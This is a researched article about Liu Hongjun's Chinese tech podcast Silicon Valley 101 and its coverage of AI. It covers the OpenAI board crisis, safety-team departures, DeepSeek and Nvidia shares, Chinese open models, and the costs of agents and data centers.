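# Hongjun and the Silicon Valley 101 podcast on frontier AI

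## Who is Hongjun, and what is Silicon Valley 101?

Hongjun (泓君), full name Liu Hongjun (刘泓君), is the founder and chief executive of Silicon Valley 101 (硅谷101), a Chinese-language podcast, video channel and article feed about technology and business. The podcast began in February 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT. It has since expanded to cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and the companies that build them. Its episodes cover the OpenAI board crisis of 2023 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as well as weight-loss drugs, dollar-backed cryptocurrencies and running shoes.

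Her title of founder (创始人) comes from Sina Finance's (新浪财经) *《硅谷 101》创始人刘泓君：AI行业正从Token Maxing转向Token Efficient* (2026), a short news item about a business gathering in New York on July 20, 2026, where she chaired a round table. The show's own description, reproduced on the podcast directory Pod Engine's *硅谷101* page, says that "media person Hongjun" (媒体人泓君) started it. The two accounts are consistent, and neither mentions a co-founder. In Chinese, "media person" can mean a reporter, editor or presenter, and the description names no newspaper or broadcaster, so her career before 2020 remains unclear.

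Hongjun owns the Silicon Valley 101 title and shares the hosting with others. Of three episodes from April 2025 that Pod Engine summarizes, she hosted one, on diversity policies in American universities and companies. Liu Yiming (刘一鸣) hosted another, on the rocket company Rocket Lab. For the third, on tariffs, the directory lists Liu Yiming and He Bi as hosts but also lists He Bi as a guest, which suggests that nobody checked the summaries closely. Even so, they are enough to show that Hongjun does not host every episode.

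### Format, size and audience

The show's makers call it an in-depth interview program and a technology podcast. In a typical episode, one or more people with working knowledge of a subject, such as an investor, an engineer or a doctoral student, talk for over an hour. According to 硅谷101's *Episode Archive*, the first episode aired on February 10, 2020, and the total has reached 242. That figure includes a few unnumbered items, such as a three-minute call for listeners to send in recordings about their "AI moment".

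The podcast releases a little under one numbered episode a week, judging by the 45 from E174 to E218, which came out between December 1, 2024 and December 14, 2025. Their median length is 69 minutes, and 41 of the 45 run between 50 and 90 minutes. The shortest is a 33-minute collage of listeners' stories about AI, and the longest is an episode of an hour and 43 minutes about a company that buys bitcoin.

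That length is less unusual for a Chinese podcast than it may look. *对话的力量* (Li 李, 2025), a Fudan University study made with the podcast app Xiaoyuzhou (小宇宙), found that episodes on the app average 59 minutes and that about 61% of users listen to an episode to the end. Silicon Valley 101 is more unusual in how long it has kept going. Among the 1,540 podcast hosts who answered the Fudan survey, the median host had released 16 episodes, and only 5.1% treated podcasting as their main job.

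Part of the audience lives outside China. Rephonic's directory page for *硅谷101* shows the podcast at number 20 in Apple's technology chart for Canada, 24 in Australia and 32 in both the United States and Britain. Chart positions change daily and don't show how many people listen, but for a Mandarin program they suggest a sizeable following among Chinese speakers abroad. The same page lists a separate feed labeled "China edition" (中国版).

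The show also gets money from sponsors, at least some of the time. In early 2026 it released an episode on the fall in software company shares after Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, launched a set of workplace plug-ins. The episode's description on Rephonic opens by crediting a sponsor, the Chinese company Bairong Yunchuang (百融云创). It also includes talk of a "funeral" for the software industry and a question about where employees will fit in an age of joint rule by "silicon and carbon". This is promotional copy, so it would be a poor guide to what any one person at the show believes about AI.

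### Chen Qian's interviews, and how they reach readers in China

Hongjun's colleague Chen Qian (陈茜) does many of the long interviews on AI. Silicon Valley 101's listing includes her name in the tags for its November 2023 episode about the turmoil at OpenAI. By the summer of 2026, she was the named interviewer in two of the show's most substantial pieces on Chinese AI.

One of them is a conversation with Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who had just visited AI laboratories in Beijing and Hangzhou. He talked about Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run (Chinese sources usually say 开源, "open source"). The text first appeared on WeChat, a messaging app where Chinese publishers run subscription accounts. The business news site Huxiu (虎嗅网) republished it on July 8 as *美国AI研究员的中国之旅* (2026), crediting the show's WeChat account.

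Three weeks later TMTPost (钛媒体) published *对话叶奇意*, Chen Qian's interview with Ye Qiyi (叶奇意), who goes by Kiwi. Ye, an investor, led the food-delivery company Meituan's investment in Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models. The piece is 21,458 characters long and is bylined "Silicon Valley 101" rather than with a person's name. So someone in Shanghai can read the show's interview at length without opening a podcast app or YouTube.

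This route can make it hard to tell who said what. An article of this kind has an unsigned introduction, written on the show's behalf as "we", followed by Chen Qian's questions and the guest's answers. In the Kiwi piece, the introduction presents Moonshot's K3 as the next Chinese open model to shock Silicon Valley after DeepSeek. Kiwi begins by warning that she is "not someone who really understands AI" or models, and has merely been lucky in her company. A reader who saw the claim about K3 in a summary could easily credit it to her, or to Hongjun, who does not appear in the exchange.

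Sites that republish an interview can add their own text, as Huxiu did by placing a digest above the Lambert interview. The digest puts the gap between Chinese and American models on standard benchmarks at six to nine months, while the page's short description puts the United States five to six months ahead. Lambert is American, and his answers appear in Chinese, presumably in translation. His argument is still clear enough, but a single figure or striking phrase should come from his answers, not from the digest or description.

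Hongjun's own words are scarcer than the show's output would suggest. The evidence on how she and the show have treated AI consists of episode listings, published interview texts and reported remarks, and only the remarks directly represent her views. In the New York item, for example, Sina Finance summarized her comments on Chinese open models and on the price of tokens, the small units of text that a language model reads and writes and by which suppliers usually charge. According to a note at the foot of the item, the site works from shorthand notes taken in the room, which the speakers have not reviewed. The gist is therefore probably right, though the exact wording may not be hers.

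### How much of the show is about AI

Silicon Valley 101's episode listings allow a rough check of whether AI has come to dominate the podcast, as its name might lead one to expect. The count below covers all 45 numbered episodes from E174 to E218, which run through the end of 2025.

An episode counts as an AI episode if its title or blurb is mainly about AI software, the people who use it, or the industry that builds it. Episodes about robots have their own row because they are as much about hands, motors and factories as about models.

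| Main subject | Episodes | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 15 | DeepSeek, Google's Gemini, agents, chatbots, data centers |
| Medicine, biology and the brain | 7 | Weight-loss drugs, drug prices, gene editing, brain interfaces, hair loss |
| Cryptocurrency and digital finance | 6 | Four on stablecoins, one on a bitcoin-buying company, one on shares traded as crypto tokens |
| Consumer brands | 4 | Running shoes, sportswear, celebrity cosmetics, Japanese restaurant chains |
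| Robots | 3 | Open models for robots, robot hands, investment |
| Quantum computing | 2 | Rival designs, Google and Microsoft |
| Space | 2 | SpaceX and Rocket Lab |
| Politics and trade | 2 | Tariffs, diversity policies |
| Film and media | 2 | A documentary director, the bidding for Warner Bros. |
| Other | 2 | Management training at Procter & Gamble, trading cards |

AI is by far the largest subject, with 15 of the 45 episodes, or a third. Its share hardly changed over the year: five of the first 15 episodes, four of the next 11, and six of the last 19. The total depends on what counts as AI. The most borderline inclusion is an episode on 3D digital humans, which counts here because its tags include generating 3D figures and video from text. Without it, the total is 14. Adding the robot episodes to the 15 gives 18. Adding every episode whose blurb even mentions AI, including one on gene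 editing and one with a film director, gives 22, or just under half.

An earlier part of the archive seems more focused on AI. Between November 2023 and March 2024, the months after the OpenAI crisis, Silicon Valley 101 lists 18 episodes with titles, and by the same rule nine of them are about AI. They range from OpenAI's governance to a test of ten AI tools for making video and sound. This is weak evidence of a decline, because the numbers are small and the months were exceptional, but it does count against the idea that the show has steadily become an AI podcast.

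The 15 AI episodes lean toward agents, money and daily life. Five, all released between May and September 2025, are about agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. At least six have titles or blurbs about money. One is about why Nvidia's shares fell after DeepSeek's success when cheap open models ought to raise demand for chips. Another is about how start-ups that sell agents can survive the cost of inference, which means running a trained model to get answers. Two from the autumn cover who is paying for American data centers and where the electricity will come from. Several of the others are about daily life with the technology, with subjects such as students who say they would be miserable without it and listeners describing the moment when a machine moved them.

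None of the 45 titles and blurbs names AI safety or alignment (the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend) as its subject. A few come close. The July 2025 episode on OpenAI's agent is billed as covering the "technical challenges" on the way to a "superintelligence moment", and one on Japanese animation mentions ethical problems alongside cost and stability. The listeners' collage includes the question of whether AI should be a tool, a partner or an opponent. The gloomiest title of the year, "Humanity has no future", is that of the film director's episode.

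A blurb of one or two sentences cannot show what people said over the following hour. Guests on the agent episodes may have talked at length about losing control of such systems, or not at all. The count also begins in December 2024, a year after OpenAI's board removed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, and seven months after the company dissolved its Superalignment team, which it set up in 2023 to study how to align systems more capable than people. The count therefore misses the show's two episodes on the OpenAI board crisis and the company's unusual structure, which date from November and December 2023.

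## How did the show explain the OpenAI crisis and the safety departures?

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI removed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he was back within days. The directors said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Platformer, *OpenAI's alignment problem*). The German broadcaster DW (2023) reported in Chinese that early the next week nearly all of the company's roughly 700 employees threatened to resign unless he returned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted to remove Altman. By Monday he said he deeply regretted it, and he too threatened to quit unless the board resigned (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*).

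Silicon Valley 101 released E131, its first episode on the OpenAI crisis, on November 22, as news of Sam Altman's return came out. The episode told the story through Sutskever.

### The Swordholder episode

The title translates roughly as "The OpenAI upheaval from start to finish: the contest of two Silicon Valley forces and 'Swordholder' Ilya". In the blurb on 硅谷101, the makers say they will look at OpenAI's long-standing conflicts from Sutskever's side, because many people thought he had played the decisive part. The tags name Chen Qian, Zhou Hengxing (周恒星) and Tao Fangbo (陶芳波), but not Hongjun. Chen Qian works for the show, so the other two were probably the guests, but the listing doesn't credit a host or identify who made which argument. The account in the title can therefore be attributed only to the episode's makers, not to a particular speaker.

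The title also doesn't name the two forces, though a Chinese reader that week could easily have named them. 01.me's *The Story of Sam Altman and OpenAI* (2023), an essay first published on the question-and-answer site Zhihu on November 19, describes a fight over graphics processors, which Altman's business faction wanted for ChatGPT and a planned store for custom chatbots, while Sutskever's research faction wanted them for GPT-5, agents and safety research. DW described the split a little differently, as one between people who wanted to test AI by releasing it and people who wanted thorough laboratory tests first. American reporters gave much the same account. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, thought *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, by the journalists Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, strongly supported the theory of a split between commercial speed and cautious research.

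The show itself added the term Swordholder (执剑人), which comes from Liu Cixin's Three-Body novels. In the novels, humanity holds off an alien invasion by threatening to broadcast the location of the aliens' world. The broadcast would expose that world, and very likely Earth, to destruction by a stronger civilization. One person, the Swordholder, controls the switch. The first, Luo Ji, holds it for decades, and the aliens believe he would use it. When the gentler Cheng Xin succeeds him, the aliens attack within minutes, and she cannot bring herself to use it.

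The blurb doesn't explain the comparison, so this is an interpretation of the title. To people who know the novels, "Swordholder" means one person who alone is responsible for the whole species and may have to do something terrible to fulfill that responsibility. Sutskever's public statements made him a natural candidate. In the summer of 2023, as DW recalled, he had written that people had no way to control a potential superintelligence and could not reliably monitor systems much smarter than themselves. The title doesn't indicate which Swordholder the show's makers had in mind, but the second may fit better than the first, since Sutskever changed sides within three days.

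The comparison describes what happened poorly because Sutskever, unlike a Swordholder, needed a majority. He had one vote on a board of six, which also included Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. To remove Altman, he needed all three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, and they needed him. He has since said under oath that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

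Deterrence also depends on the other side knowing about the threat, and Sutskever hid his. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from his testimony on October 1, 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he sent his case against Altman to the independent directors by disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman knew about the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

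Of the people at OpenAI, Toner came closest to reasoning like a Swordholder that week. According to Sutskever's testimony, executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that in November 2023 his own answer was "definitely" no.

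### What Sutskever said under oath

The testimony is the best available check on the two-camps story, because it comes from the man whose viewpoint the episode adopted. Its center is a 52-page memo that he wrote at the independent directors' request. The first page accuses Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever confirmed that this was his view at the time and that he thought the right response was termination. Lawyers took him through several of the memo's examples:

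| Complaint about Altman | Main subject | Sutskever's basis for it |
|---|---|---|
| Lied to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, about what the lawyer Jason Kwon thought of a safety review | Candor, about a safety procedure | Screenshots from Murati; he did not speak to Kwon |
| Told Sutskever and his colleague Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run | Candor and management | His own experience |
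| Neither accepted nor rejected Dario Amodei's demand to run all research and have Brockman fired | Management | His general sense of the demand, which he did not know in detail |
| Set Daniela Amodei against Murati | Management | Murati told him |
| Retaliated subtly against Murati for her feedback | Management | Material from Murati; he did not speak to another person present at meetings |
| Lost his job at the start-up investor Y Combinator over similar behavior | Earlier management | Murati told him what another executive had told her |

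Only the complaint about the review bears directly on safety, and even there the charge is that Altman misreported a colleague's opinion. The complaint concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, and the deployment safety board (DSB), which reviewed models before release. When asked whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, Sutskever said he didn't know. He also didn't know whether Altman had supported or opposed the review, though in 2023 he had thought he knew. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

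This weakens the memo as proof of what Altman did, but much less as proof of why Sutskever acted. Sutskever confirmed the accusation even though he still held a financial interest in OpenAI, which had grown in value since he left, and thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) covered his trial appearance in May 2026, where he repeated the accusation. Toner gave similar testimony by video. Fortune (2026) reported that she told the court there was "no one single cause", but a pattern of behavior to do with Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight.

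The people involved also don't divide neatly between safety and commerce. On the weekend after the firing, the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, would take over OpenAI's leadership. Anthropic put safety at the center of its public case. Sutskever, who would lead the safety side in such a division, testified that he was "very unhappy about it", while the other directors were much more supportive of the merger. A month earlier, Toner had published an article that, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought this was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing her from the board.

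Sun (2025) wrote in *Ilya’s 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details*, on TMTPost's English site, that the crisis "wasn't ideology" but "governance failure." That goes a little too far. The nonprofit's directors were there to make sure that a possibly dangerous technology benefited humanity, and they could not do so if the chief executive misled them about things like safety reviews. Safety was not the main accusation, but it was a large part of why his candor mattered. E131's title reflects the fears that Sutskever brought to the board but not the complaints about lying and management, few of which were public when the episode came out.

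The trial did not settle whether the board had been right to fire Altman, because the jury was deciding only Musk's claims. Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission, while Altman argued that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to build AI that was both safe and powerful, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The jury took less than two hours to find for OpenAI and Altman on May 18, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

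Silicon Valley 101 had taken up governance much earlier, in E134 (December 17, 2023), which compared OpenAI with the Wikimedia, Linux and Mozilla foundations, three nonprofits that had taken on Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer. The episode's blurb on 硅谷101 presents Wikipedia's governance as a model for choosing directors more openly. An elected board might have had more standing with the staff who revolted, but it would not necessarily have handled the firing better, since Sutskever attributed the rushed process to the directors' inexperience "in board matters".

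### E153: a safety team ends, and the subject is marketing

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team together, left the company in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Silicon Valley 101 covered the news on June 4 in E153, a 75-minute episode. The guest was Luo Yihang (骆轶航), the founder and chief executive of the Chinese technology outlet 硅星人, according to his guest page on 硅谷101.

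The title refers to OpenAI's "deep crisis" and says Altman's excessive marketing has led to 反噬, a word for something that turns and bites its owner. In the blurb, the makers cite two pieces of bad news, the end of the Superalignment team and OpenAI's removal of a clause that had barred "military and warfare" uses of its models. They then ask what "big landmine" (大雷) may lie underneath, using a Chinese investors' term for hidden trouble in a company. The tags include "investment" and "economy" but nothing on safety or alignment. Judging by the title, blurb and tags, the episode treated the safety news mainly as evidence about whether OpenAI was sound and its chief executive believable. Luo's argument over the 75 minutes may have been broader.

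The two pieces of news raise different problems, and neither is really about marketing. The end of the Superalignment team concerns whether anyone will know how to control systems more capable than people. The military clause governed what customers could do with existing models. An army could still use an aligned model, and banning all military use would not help a company control a superintelligence.

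Quantum Bit's *Ilya leaves OpenAI insider exposure* (2024), a Chinese report from May 18, summarized the 13 posts in which Leike explained why he left. He said OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power but delivered less, and that the company did not put safety first. The Zhihu essay had described almost exactly the same fight over processors six months earlier. The two-camps story thus fits the departures of May 2024 better than the firing of November 2023, but the show's makers built their earlier episode around two forces and had moved on to Altman's image by E153.

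Sutskever's exit is harder to count as a safety departure than Leike's. Asked under oath why he left, Sutskever said he "had a big new vision" that suited a new company better. He founded that company, Safe Superintelligence, the year he left, and described its purpose as a new and different kind of research. He may have had other reasons that he preferred not to give in a lawsuit.

Holmes made a case for breaking up the team in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, published in the technology publication The Information. The case has some merit. A separate group can run short of computing power, as Leike said his did, and safety researchers who work beside the people training a model may have more influence over it. That depends on whether those researchers have any power to delay a release, which a reorganization doesn't guarantee. OpenAI later broke up its mission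 alignment team too and moved the team's seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The two groups had little in common beyond the word "alignment" in their names, because the mission alignment team's job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission.

Other reporting supports E153's emphasis on trust. Quantum Bit's report also covered OpenAI's exit terms, under which departing employees who complained could lose their equity. In *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (Goldman, 2024), Sharon Goldman presented that month's events as reviving an old problem. The question of trust was still being raised in 2026, when The New Yorker ran an 18,000-word article on Altman's trustworthiness, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed unsparingly in *OpenAI #16*. Overselling is part of that question, but exit terms that punish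 criticism are a more serious matter for safety because they discourage the people who know most about a model's risks from speaking about them.

Neither E131 nor E153 includes a statement by Hongjun on any of this, and the 2025 episode listings and her reported remarks in New York add little. The show's clearest 2026 discussion of AI risk is in Chen Qian's interview with Nathan Lambert, and the views in it are Lambert's.

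## What has the show said about the AI race, Chinese open models and agents?

In a July 2026 interview on TMTPost, the investor Ye Qiyi, who goes by Kiwi, gave Chen Qian an insider's account of how the race to answer ChatGPT began in China. She said that about a week with ChatGPT convinced her it was different from earlier AI. She had just moved from the AI industry into investing then and had not yet made a deal. She spent two or three months asking researchers and engineers who in China could build such a model, looking for people who already believed in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle roughly the full range of human intellectual work.

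Yang Zhilin (杨植麟), Moonshot's founder, was near the top of her list. He had worked on Transformer-XL and XLNet, two early language models, as a Google intern in 2019. She took their names as a sign that he wanted to build on a large scale. She pursued him for about four months, visiting his previous company three times and sending WeChat contact requests perhaps once a week.

Kiwi got a meeting with Yang by recruiting for Moonshot, which was short of engineers. She approached former colleagues from the previous generation of Chinese AI companies, which had specialized in computer vision. About 80% turned her down. Many had spent their twenties working through an earlier AI boom and had little to show for it. The few who joined Moonshot recommended her, and she met him in late April or early May 2023.

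By her account, Moonshot was also cheap when Meituan led its A1 funding round that May or June. Investors already valued two rivals, Baichuan and 01.AI, at nearly $1 billion each.

Yang summed up his goals for 2023 as "LTV": long context (handling long texts), truthfulness (not making things up), and video. Kiwi praised the alignment of Moonshot's first model, but she seems to have meant that it answered users well, not that it was safe.

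Investors tend to remember a successful bet as better reasoned than it was. The refusals are the more believable part of the story because they hardly flatter her or the company. They also suggest that Moonshot was most urgently short of people in early 2023. By 2025, people discussing Chinese AI were arguing about chips instead.

### Why did Nvidia's shares fall?

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons in writing before it answers. A week later Nvidia, which designs the processors most AI developers use, lost $589 billion in market value in one day, according to Mok in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. Silicon Valley 101 released episode E179 on February 5. In the blurb on 硅谷101, the makers say that open models like DeepSeek's will lead to more AI start-ups and so raise demand for graphics processors. Higher demand would help Nvidia, so this prediction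 doesn't explain the company's fall. The tags name the AI researcher Yubei Chen (陈羽北), who was probably the guest, but the listing names no host.

On the day of the fall, Rai and Purnell (2025) wrote in *What is China's DeepSeek* that DeepSeek's efficiency called into question the need for vast spending on the latest chips. The argument for selling was that if a small lab could come close to OpenAI's models at a fraction of the price, perhaps companies had been planning to buy too many chips.

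The opposing argument rests on the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who studied coal. When a technology uses a resource more efficiently, total use of the resource may rise because the cheaper product attracts so many new uses. The Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* credits Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, with reviving the idea in response to DeepSeek. It adds that demand must respond very strongly to price for this to happen, a condition people often leave out.

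Xinmin (2025) reported that R1 had cut the cost of inference by 97%. If the computing behind each answer fell by as much, people would have to ask for more than 33 times as many answers before total computing rose. A tenfold increase in use would leave total computing 70% lower. The puzzle in E179's blurb therefore depends on a very large increase in use. Even then, Nvidia's shares could fall if investors had expected more.

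Some writers doubted that DeepSeek caused the fall in Nvidia's stock. Understanding AI's *I don't believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia's stock* objected that DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia chips and that Wall Street took a week to react to R1. The first objection is weak, because Nvidia would still suffer if its customers needed fewer chips. The delay is harder to explain, though investors may have been slow to grasp what a technical release meant. Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, also argued that DeepSeek might be less of a danger to Nvidia than many assumed.

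The optimists soon had some support. Xinmin reported that Nvidia's shares had recovered from their fall by mid-February. Alphabet, Google's parent, planned to spend $75 billion on long-term investments in 2025, 42% more than in 2024, and Amazon planned at least $100 billion. Nvidia's biggest customers were not cutting back, though they had probably drawn up most of their plans before R1 appeared. An Nvidia dealer gave more direct evidence, telling Xinmin that two Chinese companies had rushed to buy processors after the Lunar New Year holiday to run DeepSeek's model for their users.

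Hongjun returned to the subject of Nvidia in March 2026 with E230, *1万亿收入预期背后* (2026), recorded live during the company's annual conference. The show notes name her as host and producer, and the episode had about 64,500 plays on Xiaoyuzhou after three weeks. It started from a forecast by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who expected two generations of chips to bring in $1 trillion of orders by the end of 2027. The notes list inference as a key source of that income, which fits the view that cheaper answers would increase demand for chips.

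A fall in Nvidia's share price is poor evidence that the world needs fewer chips, because the share price and demand can move in opposite directions. In November 2026 Li Zhaofeng (李炤锋) reported in *国产大模型的黄仁勋变量*, an article based on interviews with unnamed Chinese researchers and investors, that a server with eight Nvidia B300 processors cost over 20 million yuan in China, five times its January price. Nvidia's market value was more than 30% below its peak. American export controls partly explain the Chinese price.

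### What Nathan Lambert heard in Chinese labs

Nathan Lambert works on open models and has led the later stages of training at the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit. He told Chen Qian that he had spent six or seven nights in Beijing and Hangzhou on his first visit to China. The unsigned introduction on Huxiu also lists Shanghai on his route, but Lambert said only other members of his group went there. He visited Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu, Meituan, Xiaomi and others, but did not get into DeepSeek's office.

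He usually began by asking why a company built and released its own models when it could use DeepSeek's. Companies said they needed AI for their own customers and wanted to control all the technology behind it. Meituan said it had made a model because its agent products needed one. Releasing the model was secondary, though it brought in some useful feedback. These practical reasons don't suggest that Chinese labs give models away as part of a grand plan, though a visitor would be unlikely to hear about one.

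In April 2026, when Lambert asked what was holding the labs back, people soon brought up computing power. Many told him that they used chips from the Chinese company Huawei for inference but hardly ever for training. In June, Meituan released LongCat-2.0, which it had trained on 50,000 Chinese-made processors after three years of work on software and reliability, according to Li. Most researchers at the leading labs still train on Nvidia chips, and one told Li that switching could take three to six months, which might be too long for a model company.

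Lambert's group also asked how AI would affect jobs and the economy, and whether scientists had a duty to think about such effects. Chinese researchers were relatively unwilling to go into this. Lambert put it down partly to company culture but mainly to a narrower environment in which people see their job as building the thing. He added that China lacks the strong podcast scene through which American researchers gain recognition and even influence their employers. (He was speaking to a Chinese-language podcast.)

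He avoided concluding from this that the researchers don't care, saying that some people may just not be used to such questions. Public relations staff also sat in on most of the formal meetings, and what people tell a foreign visitor with a press officer in the room is weak evidence of what they think about risk. He had his best conversations when he messaged a researcher and they went out for milk tea. Lambert said he follows AI largely because he expects it to bring many risks within a few years, especially social ones such as changes in how people get information.

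### How far ahead is the United States?

Huxiu's digest gives two figures for the American lead that are hard to reconcile. It puts the present gap at six to nine months, but it also gives a forecast that the generally accepted gap will widen to six to nine months, or even a year, over the next 12 months. The forecast makes more sense if the gap starts at the five to six months given in the page's description. But Li also gives six to nine months as Lambert's earlier estimate, so neither starting figure is certain.

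Lambert changed his estimate after Moonshot released Kimi K3 that summer.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Lambert, in Huxiu's page description, July 2026 | American and Chinese models | 5 to 6 months |
| Lambert, in Huxiu's digest, July 2026 | The same, on standard benchmarks | 6 to 9 months |
| Lambert after Kimi K3, as reported by Li | American and Chinese models | 3 to 5 months |

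Lambert's revision is in the opposite direction from the digest's forecast. None of these estimates covers unreleased models. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie (唐杰), warned that American companies had such models, so the gap might not have narrowed at all. According to Huxiu's digest, the American lead is also larger in real use than on benchmarks.

The gap could also open again if Chinese developers lose access to distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, which some of them have relied on. Li reports that Anthropic said in October it had cut the amount unauthorized distillers were getting from Claude by about 90% to 99%. A training-data supplier told Li that this might hurt Chinese labs more than the chip shortage does.

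### Agents and the cost of running them

In the summer of 2025 the show ran several episodes on agents, starting with who could make money from them. E200, released on July 16, took the investor's point of view. In their blurb on 硅谷101, the makers describe a time of "AI acquisition inflation", with plenty of money and few good projects, and ask which agents are worth backing. That question is hard because an agent start-up often rents its model from a company that can launch a competing product.

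Nine days later, E201 covered OpenAI's new ChatGPT Agent, and its tags include the rival agents Manus and Genspark. The show promised a hands-on test, an explanation of four underlying designs, and a discussion of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever led to success.

An agent works in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a web page, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to a running record. The model then reads the record and chooses again. Training an agent by reinforcement learning means running this loop many times, which takes a lot of computing power. The data supplier told Li that a single agent task may take an hour, and a long one five to ten hours. Teams short of processors therefore tend to skip reinforcement learning for such tasks and only fine-tune, which usually means training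 on worked examples.

This changes what "scaling" means, because a lab can run out of computing power for practice attempts without trying to build a larger model. Some of Li's researchers thought that larger models were not the only way forward. One, who favored cutting the cost of inference, said that not every model has to solve the Riemann hypothesis. Another said that getting the most out of a model of fixed size would also raise the limit on what bigger models can do. But a third thought that models with several trillion parameters would be difficult without Nvidia's next generation of chips.

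E207, from September 2025, was about start-ups facing both high inference costs and competition from the model makers. Costs climb fast when an agent's model rereads the whole record of its work at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a 50-step job involves reading 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on up to 50,000, or 1.275 million in all. A 100-step job involves reading 5.05 million, so doubling the length of the job roughly quadruples the reading. Suppliers often charge less for repeated text, which softens the effect, but a start-up with a flat monthly fee can still lose money on its heaviest users. An investor told Li that models can make up 60% to 70% of the costs of an application that generates images or short dramas.

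### Who pays for the data centers?

The title of E212, from October 2025, says that American GDP growth depends entirely on AI data centers. The blurb makes a milder claim, that a very small number of technology companies, together with financial giants, are having a disproportionate and decisive influence on the economy. The milder claim is easier to defend because data centers add less to growth than their huge budgets suggest. Spending on imported chips counts as investment, but statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP.

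Three weeks later, E215 covered where the money was coming from, whether a bubble was forming, and six ways around the electricity shortage. It described cryptocurrency miners as an overlooked force in the building boom. Miners already have sites with large power connections, which AI companies badly want because a new grid connection can take years.

Whether the boom is a bubble depends partly on how long the chips stay useful. Suppose a company spends $30 billion on processors. If it spreads the cost over three years, it records an expense of $10 billion a year. If it spreads the cost over six, the annual expense falls to $5 billion, and reported profits are higher by the difference. Li reports that Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American subprime mortgages, has accused companies including Meta and Oracle of spreading the cost over too many years.

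The notes to Hongjun's E230 list the opposite point, that processors last longer than the capital markets expect. It comes in the part about running data centers, where the speaker was presumably Alex Yeh, the founder of GMI Cloud. His company rents out processors, so he has an obvious interest in the answer. But he has some support from one of Li's researchers, who deliberately uses Nvidia's weaker H20 chips for checking work because such tasks may keep a top processor only 40% busy.

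### Hongjun on "Token Efficient"

Hongjun gave her own view of AI costs in New York on July 20, 2026, according to a Sina Finance report based on notes she had not reviewed. She said the whole market's strategy a few months earlier had been "Token Maxing", with companies including Meta and Nvidia treating each engineer's monthly token use as a measure of performance. Even large companies now found this too expensive, she said, so the industry urgently needed to become "Token Efficient" and get more done with fewer tokens. Sina's headline makes the stronger claim that the industry is already making this change.

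She also described a cheaper arrangement that she said the industry had found. A company uses a strong Chinese open model as the base and adds a closed model such as Claude Fable 5 on top, forming a group of agents. She said many tasks could then burn "only electricity", not tokens. A model on a company's own machines still reads and writes tokens, but the company doesn't pay a supplier for each one.

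In a made-up example, a company that uses 100 million tokens a month at $10 per million pays $1,000. If it moves 80% of them to a local model, the bill falls to $200, not counting hardware, power and staff. If the local model does some of the work poorly and the expensive model has to redo a quarter of what was transferred, the bill rises to $400.

Owning the machines may matter less than Hongjun's phrase suggests, because a company can also rent an open model. Willison lists the version of DeepSeek's V4 Flash from the end of July 2026 at $0.14 per million tokens read and $0.27 per million written. At those prices, the 80 million transferred tokens would cost between $11 and $22, so nearly all of the saving would come from using a cheap model rather than from running it in-house.

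The V4 Flash download is 167 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary office computer can hold in memory. If a server cost $20,000 (another invented figure), it would have to generate about 74 billion tokens to match the cost of renting, even with free electricity. A company might still want its own server if it needs to keep confidential data in the building or uses an enormous number of tokens.

Either way, the arrangement depends on Chinese labs continuing to release strong models. Lambert's hosts described releasing them as a useful extra rather than a principle, so the labs could stop if it no longer suited their business.
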